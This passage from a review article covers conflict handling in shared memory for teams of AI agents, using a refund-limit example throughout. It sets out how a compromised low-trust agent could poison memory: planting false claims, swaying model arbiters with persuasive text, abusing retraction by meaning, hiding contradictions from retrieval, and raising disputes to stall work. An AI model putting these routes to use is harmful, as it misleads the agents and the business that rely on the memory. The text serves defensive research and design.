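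The arbiter learns about a dispute by reading the claims, one of which the attacker wrote. The ticket's wording can therefore sway the arbiter, just as it can sway a trust score based on wording, whereas a fixed rule that compares tiers ignores it. Jlassi and colleagues add that model judges favour answers because of their length or position, and that auditors cannot replay the judges' decisions exactly. Jlassi and colleagues' own rule gave the same result whenever they replayed the same writes one after another. When several agents wrote at once, however, the claim that ended up active often varied between runs, so a fixed rule also needs a fixed order of writes to be fully repeatable.

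How much harm a bad judgement by the model can do depends on the model's role in the procedure. In LatticeMind's version for software projects, the model decides only when evidence and date are both tied, so a persuasive note cannot override a stronger evidence score. In the ConflictBank version, the reconciler chooses the winner, so a persuasive note might be enough to change the outcome.

For the refund desk, a model could instead decide only whether two claims concern the same subject and let the tiers determine which one prevails. An attacker would gain nothing by getting the model to link the ticket's claim to the refund limit, because the claim would then lose to the register's. The attacker could avoid the ranking by getting the model to treat the two claims as unrelated, so the memory should treat doubtful pairs as conflicts. However, in a sample of 48 pairs of claims from ordinary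 text, MELD's contradiction test found all eight real contradictions but also wrongly flagged about 13 other pairs. Under strict ranking, each such error could suppress a true lower-tier claim that contradicted nothing.

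## Keeping contradictions visible

When a memory treats one of two conflicting claims as current, it can handle the other in several ways. Suppose the register's limit of 200 euros has prevailed over the ticket's 2,000. The memory can delete the ticket's claim, keep it on record but leave it out of ordinary lookups, or return 200 euros as the current limit, marked as contested, with the ticket's claim beside it. If no rule ranks one claim above the other, the memory can return both without marking either as current.

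These four states have different effects on the payment agent, on an auditor who later investigates a wrongful refund, and on the attacker:

| State after the conflict | Payment agent | Auditor | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser deleted | gets one figure and no sign of a dispute | finds no record that the figures ever differed | needs one successful override to remove both the true limit and the evidence |
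| Loser kept but hidden | gets one figure and no sign of a dispute | finds both claims, with their writers and times | can profit from an override until somebody inspects the record |
| Winner shown as contested | gets a figure to act on and a reason to check it | finds both claims and can tell that the agent had a warning | gets the false claim read, but always next to the true one |
| Both shown, no winner | gets two figures and must decide what to do | finds both claims and an open dispute | can stop or delay refunds just by raising a dispute |

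Deleting or hiding the losing entry works well when arbitration is right, because the payment agent never sees the false figure. But if arbitration picks the wrong entry, the agent receives the false figure of 2,000 euros with no warning. Showing the conflict would provide that warning, which matters because readers in the admission benchmark of Li and colleagues almost always adopted a falsehood that nothing in the store contradicted. The system of Zhou and colleagues records disputes with a contested status, and that of Lovén and colleagues uses contradiction links, but these help a reader only if the lookup returns them.

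### StateFuse: a history that nobody can rewrite

Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, describe a memory that keeps every claim and reports conflicts to whoever reads it. Agents can add entries to its history but cannot edit or remove any. An entry can be a piece of evidence, a claim, a retraction of a claim, or a decision, which records what an agent chose to do and has no effect on which claims are active. When two copies of the memory meet, the software combines their entries by set union:

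merge(O₁, O₂) = O₁ ∪ O₂.

Nothing disappears in such a merge, and copies that hold the same entries always compute the same state, whatever order the entries arrived in.

To compute that state, the software sets aside the retracted claims and groups the rest by subject. Some subjects, such as the refund limit, can have only one value. For these, the software converts the values to a standard form, so that "€200" and "200 euros" count as the same, and compares them. If more than one value remains, it creates a conflict set that lists all the competing claims. The register's January entry and the ticket-reading agent's March entry would form one conflict set.

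A separate component, the resolver, prepares an answer for a particular task. It may pick a claim from the conflict set or abstain, but it cannot change the history. A bad choice therefore affects only one answer, and the next reader can still see both claims. A language model can act as the resolver, but if its output is malformed or names a claim outside the set, the conflict stays unresolved.

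Agents correct the memory by retracting claims. They can retract a single claim by its identifier, or retract by meaning, which removes every claim with the same subject and value, including copies that arrive later. In a test of 13 corrections, retraction by meaning restored the right value in all 13 and retraction by identifier did so in ten. Retraction by identifier failed when the correcting agent did not have the original claim's identifier.

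Retraction by meaning would be useful to finance, which could retract "the limit is 2,000 euros" once and so suppress every copy, including any that the ticket-reading agent writes next week. But the formal definition gives the same power to everyone. A claim c is active if

id(c) ∉ R₁ and meaning(c) ∉ R₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the sets of identifiers and meanings that anyone has retracted. The writer's authority does not appear in this condition. Volkov and colleagues add an optional check that rejects writers with invalid or revoked signatures, but a compromised ticket-reading agent has a valid signature. If that agent may write retractions, it can retract "the limit is 200 euros" by meaning, and finance's attempts to write 200 again will have no effect. None of the four kinds of entry lifts a retraction. A shared memory built this way would need a further rule that a source may retract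 only claims from its own tier or below.

### How StateFuse performed

Volkov and colleagues compared StateFuse with simpler designs on 282 questions with conflicting evidence from the MemoryAgentBench test set. Every design answered 97.5 per cent correctly, including one that kept only the latest value. That design did well because the newest fact was usually the right answer, but in the refund case the newest claim is false. StateFuse and a plain list of all current values exposed the contradiction in every question, while the latest-value memory and a raw log of entries exposed none.

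The researchers then switched to a cautious resolver, which abstains when the rival claims are closely matched. Accuracy fell to 64.9 per cent, while false certainty, the share of all questions answered wrongly, fell only from 2.5 to 2.1 per cent. In total, the resolver withheld 92 right answers and avoided one wrong one. Among the questions it answered, the error rate rose slightly, from 2.5 to 3.2 per cent. On this test, closeness between the claims was a poor predictor of errors.

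Abstention looked much better in a second experiment, in which an agent worked through 50 invented tasks and could check facts before acting. Every design had the same budget for checks:

| Memory | Success before checking (%) | Success after checking (%) | Wrong but confident after checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value only | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| All values kept, resolver always picks one | 60 | 80 | 20 |
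| All values kept, resolver may abstain | 80 | 100 | 0 |

Keeping the alternatives halved the rate of confident errors, and allowing abstention eliminated the rest. The plain list of values matched StateFuse exactly in both of the lower rows, so the formal conflict sets added no safety beyond what the list provided. The tasks were synthetic and included no attacker.

Volkov and colleagues recommend StateFuse as a safer way to expose contradictions, allow abstention and keep corrections traceable. They do not claim that it makes agents more accurate in general.

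### Showing conflicts when someone is lying

*Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) includes a deliberate attacker in its experiments. Three agents debated questions about long conversations for two rounds, and then a judge chose an answer. For 122 questions, the researchers planted a claim that contradicted the right answer, dated it 30 days after the original claim, and attributed it to a writer outside the debate. In one condition, the memory passed on only its top-ranked claim. In the other, it passed on all the competing claims in ranked order, with each one's writer, trust score, amount of evidence and status.

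Showing the whole set reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 of the 122. Answer quality, measured by word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.116 to 0.456, while the cost per question hardly changed. The memory ranked newer claims above older ones, which favoured the planted claim, but the agents often overruled this ranking.

The experiment compared displaying contradictions with a weak alternative, a ranking that was easy to manipulate. Ranking by authority would have put the register's figure first, but Khan and colleagues did not test how much displaying contradictions would add in that case. They also used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

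The benefit also depends on retrieval, because the memory can show a conflict only if it retrieves both claims. The first runs limited the memory to 40 candidate claims per question, which included only 12 of the 51 planted contradictions. Successful attacks fell from 5 to 3, which could easily be chance. Raising the limit to 200 included 40 of the 51. An attacker who pushes the register's entry out of the candidates would therefore also hide the contradiction, unless the payment agent looks up the refund limit by subject.

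Khan and colleagues also tried filtering writes, but this made results worse. The filter scored each new claim partly by whether it mentioned things already in the memory, which all of the planted falsehoods did but only 53 per cent of the right answers did. Across the 122 questions, the filter rejected three writes and marked 123 stored claims as superseded, some of them true. Successful attacks rose from 7 to 9, and answer quality fell by 0.075.

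### Where contradictions disappear

A contradiction can also disappear before both sides reach the same memory. Suppose one agent reads the finance register, another reads the tickets, and both send summaries to a lead agent. If either summary omits the refund limit, the lead sees only one figure and can't tell that the sources conflict.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, traced how often this happens. They took 11 document-review tasks from a legal benchmark and altered numbers in some documents, which created 73 contradictions. Agents then wrote reports on anything that looked wrong. In some runs, one agent did everything. In others, a lead agent could choose whether to delegate reading to workers, or had to delegate all of it. Zhang and colleagues ran three models twice under each arrangement, with similar spending, and checked at each stage whether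 both of the conflicting figures were still present:

| Stage | One agent (%) | Lead may delegate (%) | Lead must delegate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents, between them, read both figures | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| The workers' reports contained both | no workers | 12.8 | 24.4 |
| The lead had both | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| The final report contained both | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

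Under compulsory delegation, agents found the most contradictions but reported the fewest. The largest loss came when workers reported to the lead. Workers had read 301 pairs of figures, but both figures reached the lead for only 106 of them. Workers dropped at least one figure in 50.5 per cent of cases when a single worker had read both, and in 73.2 per cent when different workers had read them. A worker who sees only one of the figures has no reason to think it important.

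Contradictions that reached the lead could still go unnoticed. The lead flagged the conflict in its report in 52 of 72 cases when one worker had supplied both figures, but in only 6 of 35 when the figures came from different workers.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a remedy for the loss at this handover. The best arrangement let the lead read documents itself and assign overlapping work, but it still missed three-quarters of the contradictions. Part of its advantage may come from avoiding the handover, because the two GPT models in the study created workers in fewer than half of their runs. The contradictions were all numerical and none was planted to deceive a reader, so those involving an attacker's claim might be missed more or less often.

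A shared store could help here if every worker recorded the figures it read as separate claims before summarising anything. Software could then compare the figures even if no single agent had seen both. This is an inference from where the losses occur, and it depends on how well the store preserves conflicts, which varies greatly between products. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, fed long conversations containing 541 conflicts to four memory systems. Letta's results showed the complete conflict 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 69.1 per cent for Mem0, 47.0 per cent for A-Mem and 46.2 per cent for MemOS. The systems often kept the facts but lost the context, date or source that explained why the facts differed.

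### MemClaw and the duplicate filter

Even a store with a working contradiction detector can lose contradictions if an earlier step removes them. Margalit and colleagues found this in MemClaw, a commercial memory service for teams of agents, which they built and then tested in live operation. In 50 chains of four entries, where each entry was derived from the one before, the researchers could trace every entry to the correct writer. They also found that an agent could read another team's entries if it knew their identifiers, a gap that was closed during the study.

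MemClaw checks each new entry twice. A duplicate filter immediately rejects the entry if its text is too similar to that of an existing one. The contradiction detector runs only after the entry is stored. It compares subjects and values and marks the older of two conflicting entries as outdated.

Two contradictory statements often have almost the same wording, so the filter can reject one before the detector can compare them. Margalit and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of contradictory entries. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes, and both entries survived in only 90 pairs. In all 90, the detector found the conflict and marked the older entry as outdated within about six seconds. Repetitive wording in the test, rather than the contradictions themselves, may have caused some of the rejections, but the researchers could not separate the two causes.

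At the refund desk, "the refund limit is 200 euros" and "the refund limit is 2,000 euros" would probably look like duplicates. If the filter rejects the ticket's version, the payment agent is safe, but readers of the store can't see that anyone disputed the limit. The same filter could also reject finance's own change to 250 euros. If the filter lets the ticket's version through, the detector marks the register's older entry as outdated and the override succeeds.

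Margalit and colleagues propose running the contradiction detector before the filter, or making the filter more lenient for entries with a structured subject and value, but they have not tested either change. Without an authority check, both would make overrides easier, because more low-tier claims would reach the detector, which always marks the older claim as outdated. To prevent this, the detector would have to compare tiers before marking anything as outdated.

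### A displayed falsehood gets a hearing

Showing the ticket's claim puts the attacker's text in front of an agent that might not otherwise have read it. In the SAFE-Mem experiments on GPT-5.6-terra, attacks succeeded more than twice as often when the system showed inadmissible claims with a warning as when it withheld them. *LEDGER* (2026) also supports withholding. It describes a memory in which fixed rules determine which value is current, which source takes precedence and what to delete. On a coding workload with changed facts, conflicting sources and deletion requests, the system passed on a forbidden value in 16 of 512 probes, compared with 249 when the agent received the full history. It also answered more questions correctly.

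Khan and colleagues found the reverse in one respect. Their agents answered most accurately when they could read the entire conversation, though this cost about 13 times as much. The results probably differ because the studies compared different things. Showing agents the conflicting claims helps most when the memory's own choice between them is unreliable. SAFE-Mem and LEDGER withhold claims by rules that are usually right, whereas the memory in Khan and colleagues' study preferred the newest claim, and the attacker chose the dates.

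For the refund desk, this suggests showing different readers different information. If the tiers settle a conflict, the payment agent needs only the 200-euro limit, while finance and the auditor should also see the ticket's claim. If they don't, as when finance's register and handbook give different figures, the payment agent should see both.

When an agent does see a low-tier claim, the display could state the tier of each claim. For example, it could label 200 euros from the finance register as top tier and 2,000 euros from a customer's ticket as bottom tier. Zhan and colleagues' tests of memory consolidation offer indirect evidence for this, since separate authority labels sharply reduced unauthorised actions. But Khan and colleagues displayed trust scores and writers' names instead of tiers, so the effect of showing tiers to a reader who sees two rival claims is still unmeasured.

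An agent that notices a conflict may still handle it badly. Yang and colleagues gave five models the complete evidence for conflicts that had no single right answer, and scored their responses from 0 to 4 on each of five abilities. The models were better at recognising a conflict than at adjusting their confidence to it. All five were worst at asking for the missing information, and even the best model averaged less than 15 points out of 20. Yang and colleagues then had three of the models choose an action, such as verifying, deferring or making a reversible trial, before writing a response. All three matched their confidence to the evidence better, although one covered less of what the decision required. The retailer knows who sets the limit, so it doesn't have to leave this choice to the model. It can instruct the payment agent to pay up to 200 euros and refer anything larger to finance.

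### Disputes that block action

If every contradiction makes agents stop, an attacker can block them without anyone believing the false claim. A customer with a grudge could stop the team from acting on the refund limit, the delivery charges and the returns period by contradicting all three in a single ticket. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that search the web, calls this outcome "cognitive paralysis". The planted document leaves the model unable to answer without deceiving it, which counts as a successful denial-of-service attack under the judging instructions. Even without an attacker, StateFuse's cautious resolver withheld a third of its answers on MemoryAgentBench.

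The simplest protection is to keep the top-tier value in force while a dispute is open. The payment agent continues to pay up to 200 euros, and the conflicting ticket only prompts a question to finance. An attacker who raises a dispute can then only take up some of finance's time. However, a mistaken limit also stays in force until finance replies. This rule follows from ranking by authority, but neither Khan and colleagues nor Volkov and colleagues tested it.

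The nearest published design is PerMIT, in which users confirm shared entries that come from untrusted sources. When a user rejects an entry, the system flags it and stops it from gaining further trust, but other users can still use it after confirming it themselves. The next 31 eligible users who need the entry form a panel, which clears the entry if twenty accept it and removes it if twelve reject it. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, which modelled reviewers as random processes with set error rates, these thresholds kept the chance of clearing a false entry and the chance of removing a good one both below 1 per cent. The design also assumes that no single user is the authority on an entry, so the retailer would have to exempt the refund limit to prevent twelve customers from voting it out.

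Limits on the number of disputes would protect finance's time. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes several restrictions on disputes for a knowledge base that agents maintain together. Only agents with a good record may dispute an entry. Each may raise up to a fixed number of disputes in a given period, and loses reputation when a dispute fails. Once an entry reaches its maximum number of disputes, it keeps its current status and goes to an administrator. Johnson simulated the wider system with 100 agents, but the simulation did not test the dispute limits, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

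Two of these rules would need changes at the refund desk. The ticket-reading agent passes on every customer's claims, so with a limit per agent, one persistent customer could use up the allowance for all the others. The memory should count disputes per customer instead, although a customer can open several accounts. The maximum per entry could also protect a false claim that has already become current. Accomplices of whoever wrote it could raise weak disputes until no more are allowed, and the claim would then stand until an administrator looked at it.

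Another approach makes the disputer pay a deposit. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) applies it to claims for compensation when an agent's action has caused a loss. The claimant deposits b, and a challenger deposits γb. If the challenger has a probability p of being right and spends c on checking the claim, the expected gain from a challenge is

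pb − (1 − p)γb − c.

This is positive only if p > (γ + c/b)/(1 + γ). With equal deposits and free checking, a challenge pays only when it is more likely than not to succeed. But the formula leaves out anything the challenger gains from the dispute itself, and a saboteur might accept losing a deposit to halt a day's refunds. The design deals with this separately by letting the agent take its next action while a challenge is open.

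### Reviewers who tire

Every dispute that reaches finance takes somebody's attention. If the desk handles 500 tickets a day and one in 100 contradicts a policy, finance receives about 1,800 disputes a year, nearly all of them groundless. A clerk who has dismissed several hundred in a row may also dismiss a genuine correction, or approve a false limit to clear the queue.

Adding reviewers cannot fully make up for careless reviewing. Suppose a panel has 31 independent and honest reviewers, as in PerMIT, and clears an entry when at least 20 accept it. If each reviewer accepts a false entry 30 per cent of the time, the panel clears it fewer than 1 in 10,000 times. If tiredness raises each reviewer's error rate to 50 per cent, the panel clears it about 7.5 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues found in their simulations that correlated errors increase the risk further, which is a concern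 if all the reviewers are at the end of the same shift.

It is better to send reviewers fewer cases. Ten tickets that all put the limit at 2,000 euros can be treated as one dispute, and a retraction by meaning, as in StateFuse, would retract all ten at once. In a simulated community of 120 PerMIT users, relying on one another's confirmations saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38 per cent. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much effort human reviewers need, or how their accuracy changes over a long day.

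## Corrections from low-authority agents and errors by high-authority ones

Ranking claims by authority works best when the top-ranked source is also the best informed, and the main objection to strict tiers is that it often isn't. The lowest-ranked agent may have the most contact with the outside world, so it may be the first to learn that a fact has changed.

Suppose that on 1 March finance really raised the refund limit from 200 to 2,000 euros and announced the change in a notice to customers, but nobody updated the register. On 3 March, a customer attaches the notice to a ticket, and the ticket-reading agent records the new limit. The memory now contains the same two claims as in the attack, with the same sources and dates.

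Any rule that uses only these records must give the same answer in both cases. Keeping 200 stops the attacker but denies honest customers refunds that the retailer now allows, while switching to 2,000 pays the attacker as well as the customers. The attached notice does not show which case it is, because a forger can copy its wording and layout. In Singh's simulations, capping trust by channel nearly halved accuracy when true corrections came through a low-trust channel. To tell the two cases apart, the memory needs information that the attacker does not control, which finance has.

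### Challenging a fact without changing it

An agent that challenges a value, rather than overriding it, leaves the value in place and asks the authoritative source to check it. The ticket-reading agent therefore needs permission to challenge the refund limit, but not to change it. Finance replies that the limit is still 200 euros if the ticket is an attack, or updates the register if the notice is genuine.

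A workable challenge could have six steps:

1. The ticket-reading agent identifies the disputed claim, the value given in the ticket and the ticket itself. The memory's software records the channel.
2. The software merges the challenge with any open one about the same claim and value. The register's 200 euros stays current.
3. The software sends finance a question, using contact details that the retailer already holds and never those in the ticket. It asks what the limit is, not whether 2,000 is correct, so that a busy clerk has to look up the figure.
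4. Until finance replies, the payment agent pays up to 200 euros and holds larger refunds.
5. Finance replies through its own authenticated channel and either confirms the old value or writes a new one. A new value then has finance's authority, not the ticket's.
6. If finance misses the deadline, the software sends the question to a named deputy. Silence never makes the ticket's value current.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a similar separation for engineering work. Agents hand over tasks by sending references to registered facts, and these messages cannot rewrite the facts. Each recipient rechecks the evidence before using it. Even if all the agents agree on a change, it must still meet the conditions for taking effect.

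The hold on larger refunds should be a field that the payment tool reads, not a sentence in a handover note. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to valid restrictions when agents hand over work. Agents that received the restrictions directly from the stored state took no forbidden actions. After several rounds of compression, 97.2 per cent of the restrictions had lost their force. In one example, missing authorisation became an optional check. After this compression, agents took the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent of cases.

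### Expiry dates on authoritative facts

A challenge depends on somebody noticing the change, but an expiry date makes the software ask finance even if nobody has noticed. Suppose finance changes the limit once a year, at a random time, and never updates the register unprompted. With monthly checks, the register would be wrong for an average of half a month after each change, or about 4 per cent of the time. With quarterly checks, that would rise to about 12 per cent. Monthly checks would require only 12 short replies a year from finance.

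When a fact expires, the system should check it rather than delete it. If the register's 200 euros disappeared on its expiry date, the ticket's 2,000 could be the only claim left, and an attacker would only have to wait for that date. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations in which each entry can have an expiry time. Its "expire" operation can delete, archive or demote old entries, but cannot ask the source to confirm them. Munirathinam also found that the connectors for three of five memory products treated an expiry request with no conditions as matching every entry. Low-tier agents should therefore not be able to run this operation on finance's records.

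The payment agent could also read the limit from the register before every payment instead of keeping a copy. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared rereading with several ways of repairing memory. Two small models listed patients' medications from hospital records after a source had revoked or replaced a document. On short records, a memory with local repairs used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as rereading the current documents. On records of about 10,000 tokens, memory used fewer tokens overall than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the permitted sources used fewer still.

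When a document changed, each model adopted the new value in all 13 cases after rereading, compared with 8 or 9 after rebuilding or repairing its memory. The differences in overall success, which also required the models to keep every other medication, were not statistically significant. A refund limit is one short field, so rereading it should take little compute. Rereading ensures that the payment agent uses the limit currently in the register, but does not help when the register itself is out of date.

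### Agents that inherit outdated limits

Agents are poor at choosing for themselves which inherited limits to check. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to its source record, and let them inspect two of the records before deciding. One memory prohibited reusing a discount that had lost customers. A newer record had lifted the ban, but nobody had updated the memory. An agent that inspected the memory's source would also receive the newer record.

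Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI inspected the outdated prohibition's source in only about a fifth of episodes. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, they inspected the memory's source in about 70 per cent. The models followed the prohibition in 77.3 per cent of episodes when it was present, and in 74.7 per cent both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

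The models nearly always decided correctly once they saw the correction. When Nakayashiki reserved one of the two inspections for the prohibition's source, decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. For ten other models, they rose from 92 to 247 out of 250. The problem was also much smaller for agents with four inspections, who reached the right source 88.7 per cent of the time.

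Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory did not measurably help. Three of the sources had changed, and the dates did not show which change mattered. In a separate test, Nakayashiki told agents to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the possible actions. Correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated limit in that test also blocked the most tempting action, so the instruction may work less well elsewhere.

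These small, scripted scenarios do not show how often limits become outdated in real memories. But a refund limit is the same kind of memory, because it appears settled and restricts what the agent may do. Displaying an expiry date beside it may have little effect, so the software should check the date itself.

### When the top-tier source is wrong

Tiers increase the damage when the top source is wrong. Suppose a thief uses the finance connector's credentials to write a limit of 2,000 euros, or a clerk types an extra zero. Every agent then relies on the false figure, and strict ranking stops lower tiers from correcting it. Under majority voting, the finance connector would have had only one vote.

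Challenges to a recent change should go to somebody who did not make it. If the thief also controls finance's mailbox, the question about the limit goes to the thief, who will confirm the false figure.

This applies separation of duty, a principle central to David Clark and David Wilson's model of commercial security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). A business divides an operation among several people so that nobody can complete it alone. In a purchase, for example, one person approves the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. Clark and Wilson also required staff to change important data only through certified procedures, and barred whoever certified a procedure from running it. Before unverified input could become trusted data, a procedure had to validate or reject it, much as a challenge does.

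At the retailer, one finance employee could propose a new limit and another would have to approve it. The same rule should cover changes to the tiers, because anyone who can move the ticket form to the top tier can change the limit without editing the register.

A second approver reduces honest mistakes if the two people work from different evidence. If clerks mistype one entry in 200, and an approver who checks the signed decision catches nine in ten of those mistakes, the error rate falls to one in 2,000. If the approver only compares the entry with the clerk's own note, which contains the same mistake, the rate stays at one in 200.

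Shared weaknesses also limit the protection against theft. Suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance per year of getting into each of two employees' accounts. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both is 0.04 per cent. But if one administrator can reset both passwords, and the thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting into that administrator's account, the chance that the thief can use both accounts rises to about 1.04 per cent, nearly all of it from the administrator's account.

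Separation of duty also fails if the two employees collude, rely on the same forged memo or approve everything without checking it. Waiting for a second person delays urgent corrections, so the retailer could let one employee suspend large refunds but require two to raise the limit.

An approval step may not provide separation of duty. In Munirathinam's software, a reviewer can compare a proposed write with the current memory before accepting it. But writes skip this review by default, and all reviewers log in with the same token, so the software cannot prove that two different people agreed. An optional feature also approves a pattern automatically after enough consistent decisions, so an attacker could submit harmless writes until similar ones no longer needed review. Munirathinam has not yet tested the review screen with outside users.

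### MemTX: checking claims before agents act on them

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a shared memory that treats recording a claim and accepting it as separate events. An agent first stages the claim in a transaction, a group of operations that works from a fixed snapshot of the memory. Other agents normally cannot see the claim until it passes four checks, in this order:

1. **Evidence.** The writer's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority of 0.9 or more.
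2. **Validity.** The current time must fall within the claim's period of validity.
3. **Conflict.** If a rival claim has entered memory since the snapshot, the new claim fails as out of date, whatever its authority. Otherwise, a claim with higher authority replaces the old one and a claim with lower authority fails. Equal authority from different sources leads to a review by the user.
4. **Dependence.** The claim fails if anything it derives from is awaiting revocation.

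The ticket's 2,000-euro claim would fail the conflict check because the register has more authority. A genuine correction would fail the same way. MemTX quarantines failed claims and records the reason, but it does not check them against the authoritative source. The retailer would have to add a procedure for challenging the register.

The exemption in the evidence check would help a thief who controlled the finance connector only slightly, because the thief could state high confidence instead. Changing the exemption had no effect on safety in scripted tests. The conflict check is more dangerous because it would let the thief's claim replace the true limit.

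MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while any staged claim outside the transaction's snapshot is waiting to be checked. A stricter rule for transactions with outside effects requires the snapshot to contain at least one claim with the highest status, "action-safe". But that claim can be unrelated to the action, and the main tests with language models did not use this rule.

Li and colleagues built 90 main test cases, 60 with a trap and 30 that checked whether legitimate work could proceed. Another 56 cases combined several faults. In 24 refund episodes, they also measured how often an irreversible action relied on a wrong value. They compared MemTX with their own versions of five published systems and three variants that each added one MemTX feature. The table shows the best result among those eight alternatives on each measure:

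| Model | Main cases solved: MemTX / best alternative (%) | Harder cases solved: MemTX / best alternative (%) | Harmful refund episodes: MemTX / best alternative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 / 82.2 | 87.5 / 67.9 | 0 / 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.1 / 67.8 | 51.8 / 44.6 | 0 / 12.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94.4 / 83.3 | 89.3 / 73.2 | 0 / 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92.2 / 81.1 | 91.1 / 67.9 | 0 / 25.0 |
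| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 / 77.8 | 92.9 / 76.8 | 0 / 25.0 |

The small deficit on GPT-5.5 is not statistically significant. Removing any one of the conflict check, permission inheritance or the repair of derived claims lowered the score on the main cases by about 11 percentage points. Li and colleagues designed the cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so the results are better evidence that its parts work than that it would prevent most failures in practice.

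Two groups of harder cases exposed gaps. In one, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source, so the software had no link to check. Every system failed all of these cases with every model. An agent could copy the ticket's figure into a handover in the same way.

In the other case, the memory correctly rejected an outdated write, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction. The new snapshot already contained the rival claim, so the write no longer counted as late, and the conflict check compared only authority. On the second attempt, an outdated figure from a top-tier source could therefore replace a newer one from a lower-tier source.

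### Repairing memory after an override

Suppose finance discovers on 20 March that agents have relied on the false 2,000-euro limit since 3 March. Restoring the 200-euro limit would not undo the effects of the error. The support lead's handover still contains the false figure, another agent has recorded that several large refunds qualify for payment, and some of the money has already been paid out.

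*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when somebody corrects only the original fact. On questions affected by an outdated conclusion, accuracy was 90.7 per cent when the conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6 per cent when the researchers removed it.

One remedy is to return the whole memory to an earlier state. *MemTxn*, a different system from MemTX, saves the current values before an update and can restore them without knowing which entries a fault has changed. It restored the complete state in controlled tests. But restoring the state of 2 March would also take more than two weeks of honest entries out of use.

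MemTX instead follows the recorded links from the false claim to everything derived from it. It revokes derived claims and quarantines summaries so that agents can rebuild them from sound sources. It marks reversible actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones, such as completed refunds, for people to handle. A program searched 5.5 million states of a reduced version and found no accepted claim that still depended on a revoked one. The repair misses anything derived from the false claim if nobody recorded the link.

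Conclusions with both good and bad sources need more care. Suppose an agent has recorded that an order qualifies for a refund, under a rule that requires either an amount within the limit or a manager's approval. If a manager approved the refund, the conclusion still holds after the limit is corrected, but it would fail if the rule required both conditions.

The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a conclusion if at least one of its direct sources is unaffected. Chae and colleagues point out that this leaves errors in place when a conclusion needs several sources at once. The method corrected the failed answer in 85.3 per cent of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3 per cent when a language model decided what to repair. The method also preserved every good memory.

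The repairs did not always last. When the researchers asked the final question again with only the repaired memory, 26.6 per cent of the corrected answers were wrong, compared with 12.1 per cent for repairs chosen by a language model. Rerunning most of the agent's earlier steps lowered the figure to 7.1 per cent but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

Chae and colleagues propose a more precise rule, in which the memory records a certificate for each conclusion. A certificate is a set of source values that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other sources' values are. In the refund example, the manager's approval is a certificate if either condition is enough, but the certificate must include both conditions if the refund rule requires both. The agent keeps the conclusion while its certificate is unchanged, and otherwise works it out again from all its sources. Chae and colleagues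 prove that this keeps every conclusion consistent with the current facts if the rules and dependencies are fixed and agents apply the rules correctly.

In their tests, a language model recorded which memories supported each conclusion. In five-step chains, following the recorded links from a corrected fact found only about half of the conclusions derived from it, but at least 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The tests did not include an attacker trying to deceive the model about which memories mattered.

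Agents also tend to lose good memories when they clean up bad ones. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3 per cent of successfully poisoned cases, but did so without losing any required memory in only 56.1 per cent. The rate of complete repair ranged from 21.2 to 93.3 per cent, and both extremes came from the same memory product, A-MEM, combined with different agent systems and models.

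Munirathinam tested memorywire's recovery operations on PurgeBench, a benchmark that plants 30 hostile entries in a memory. Each recovery procedure receives the score

[2EU/(E + U)] × R,

where E measures the removal of hostile entries, U the useful memory retained and R the resistance to the hostile content's return. Doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero. The best of seven procedures deleted entries from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. Content filters from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036, because the false entries read like ordinary facts. Munirathinam created both the software and the benchmark, so these figures need independent confirmation.

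The refund desk would have to record the individual ticket or customer as the source. If it recorded only the ticket form, the procedure would delete every honest customer's notes too. Retracting by meaning, as in StateFuse, could also remove copies of the false limit stored under other sources.

The hardest entries to repair came from trusted sources and mixed a hostile instruction with legitimate content. No automatic procedure in the tests removed them without destroying good memories. The support lead's handover poses the same problem if it contains next week's rota as well as the false limit. memorywire's recovery tool hides any such entries it detects so that a person can review them. Munirathinam suggests cutting out only the harmful passage in future, which would let the team keep the rota.
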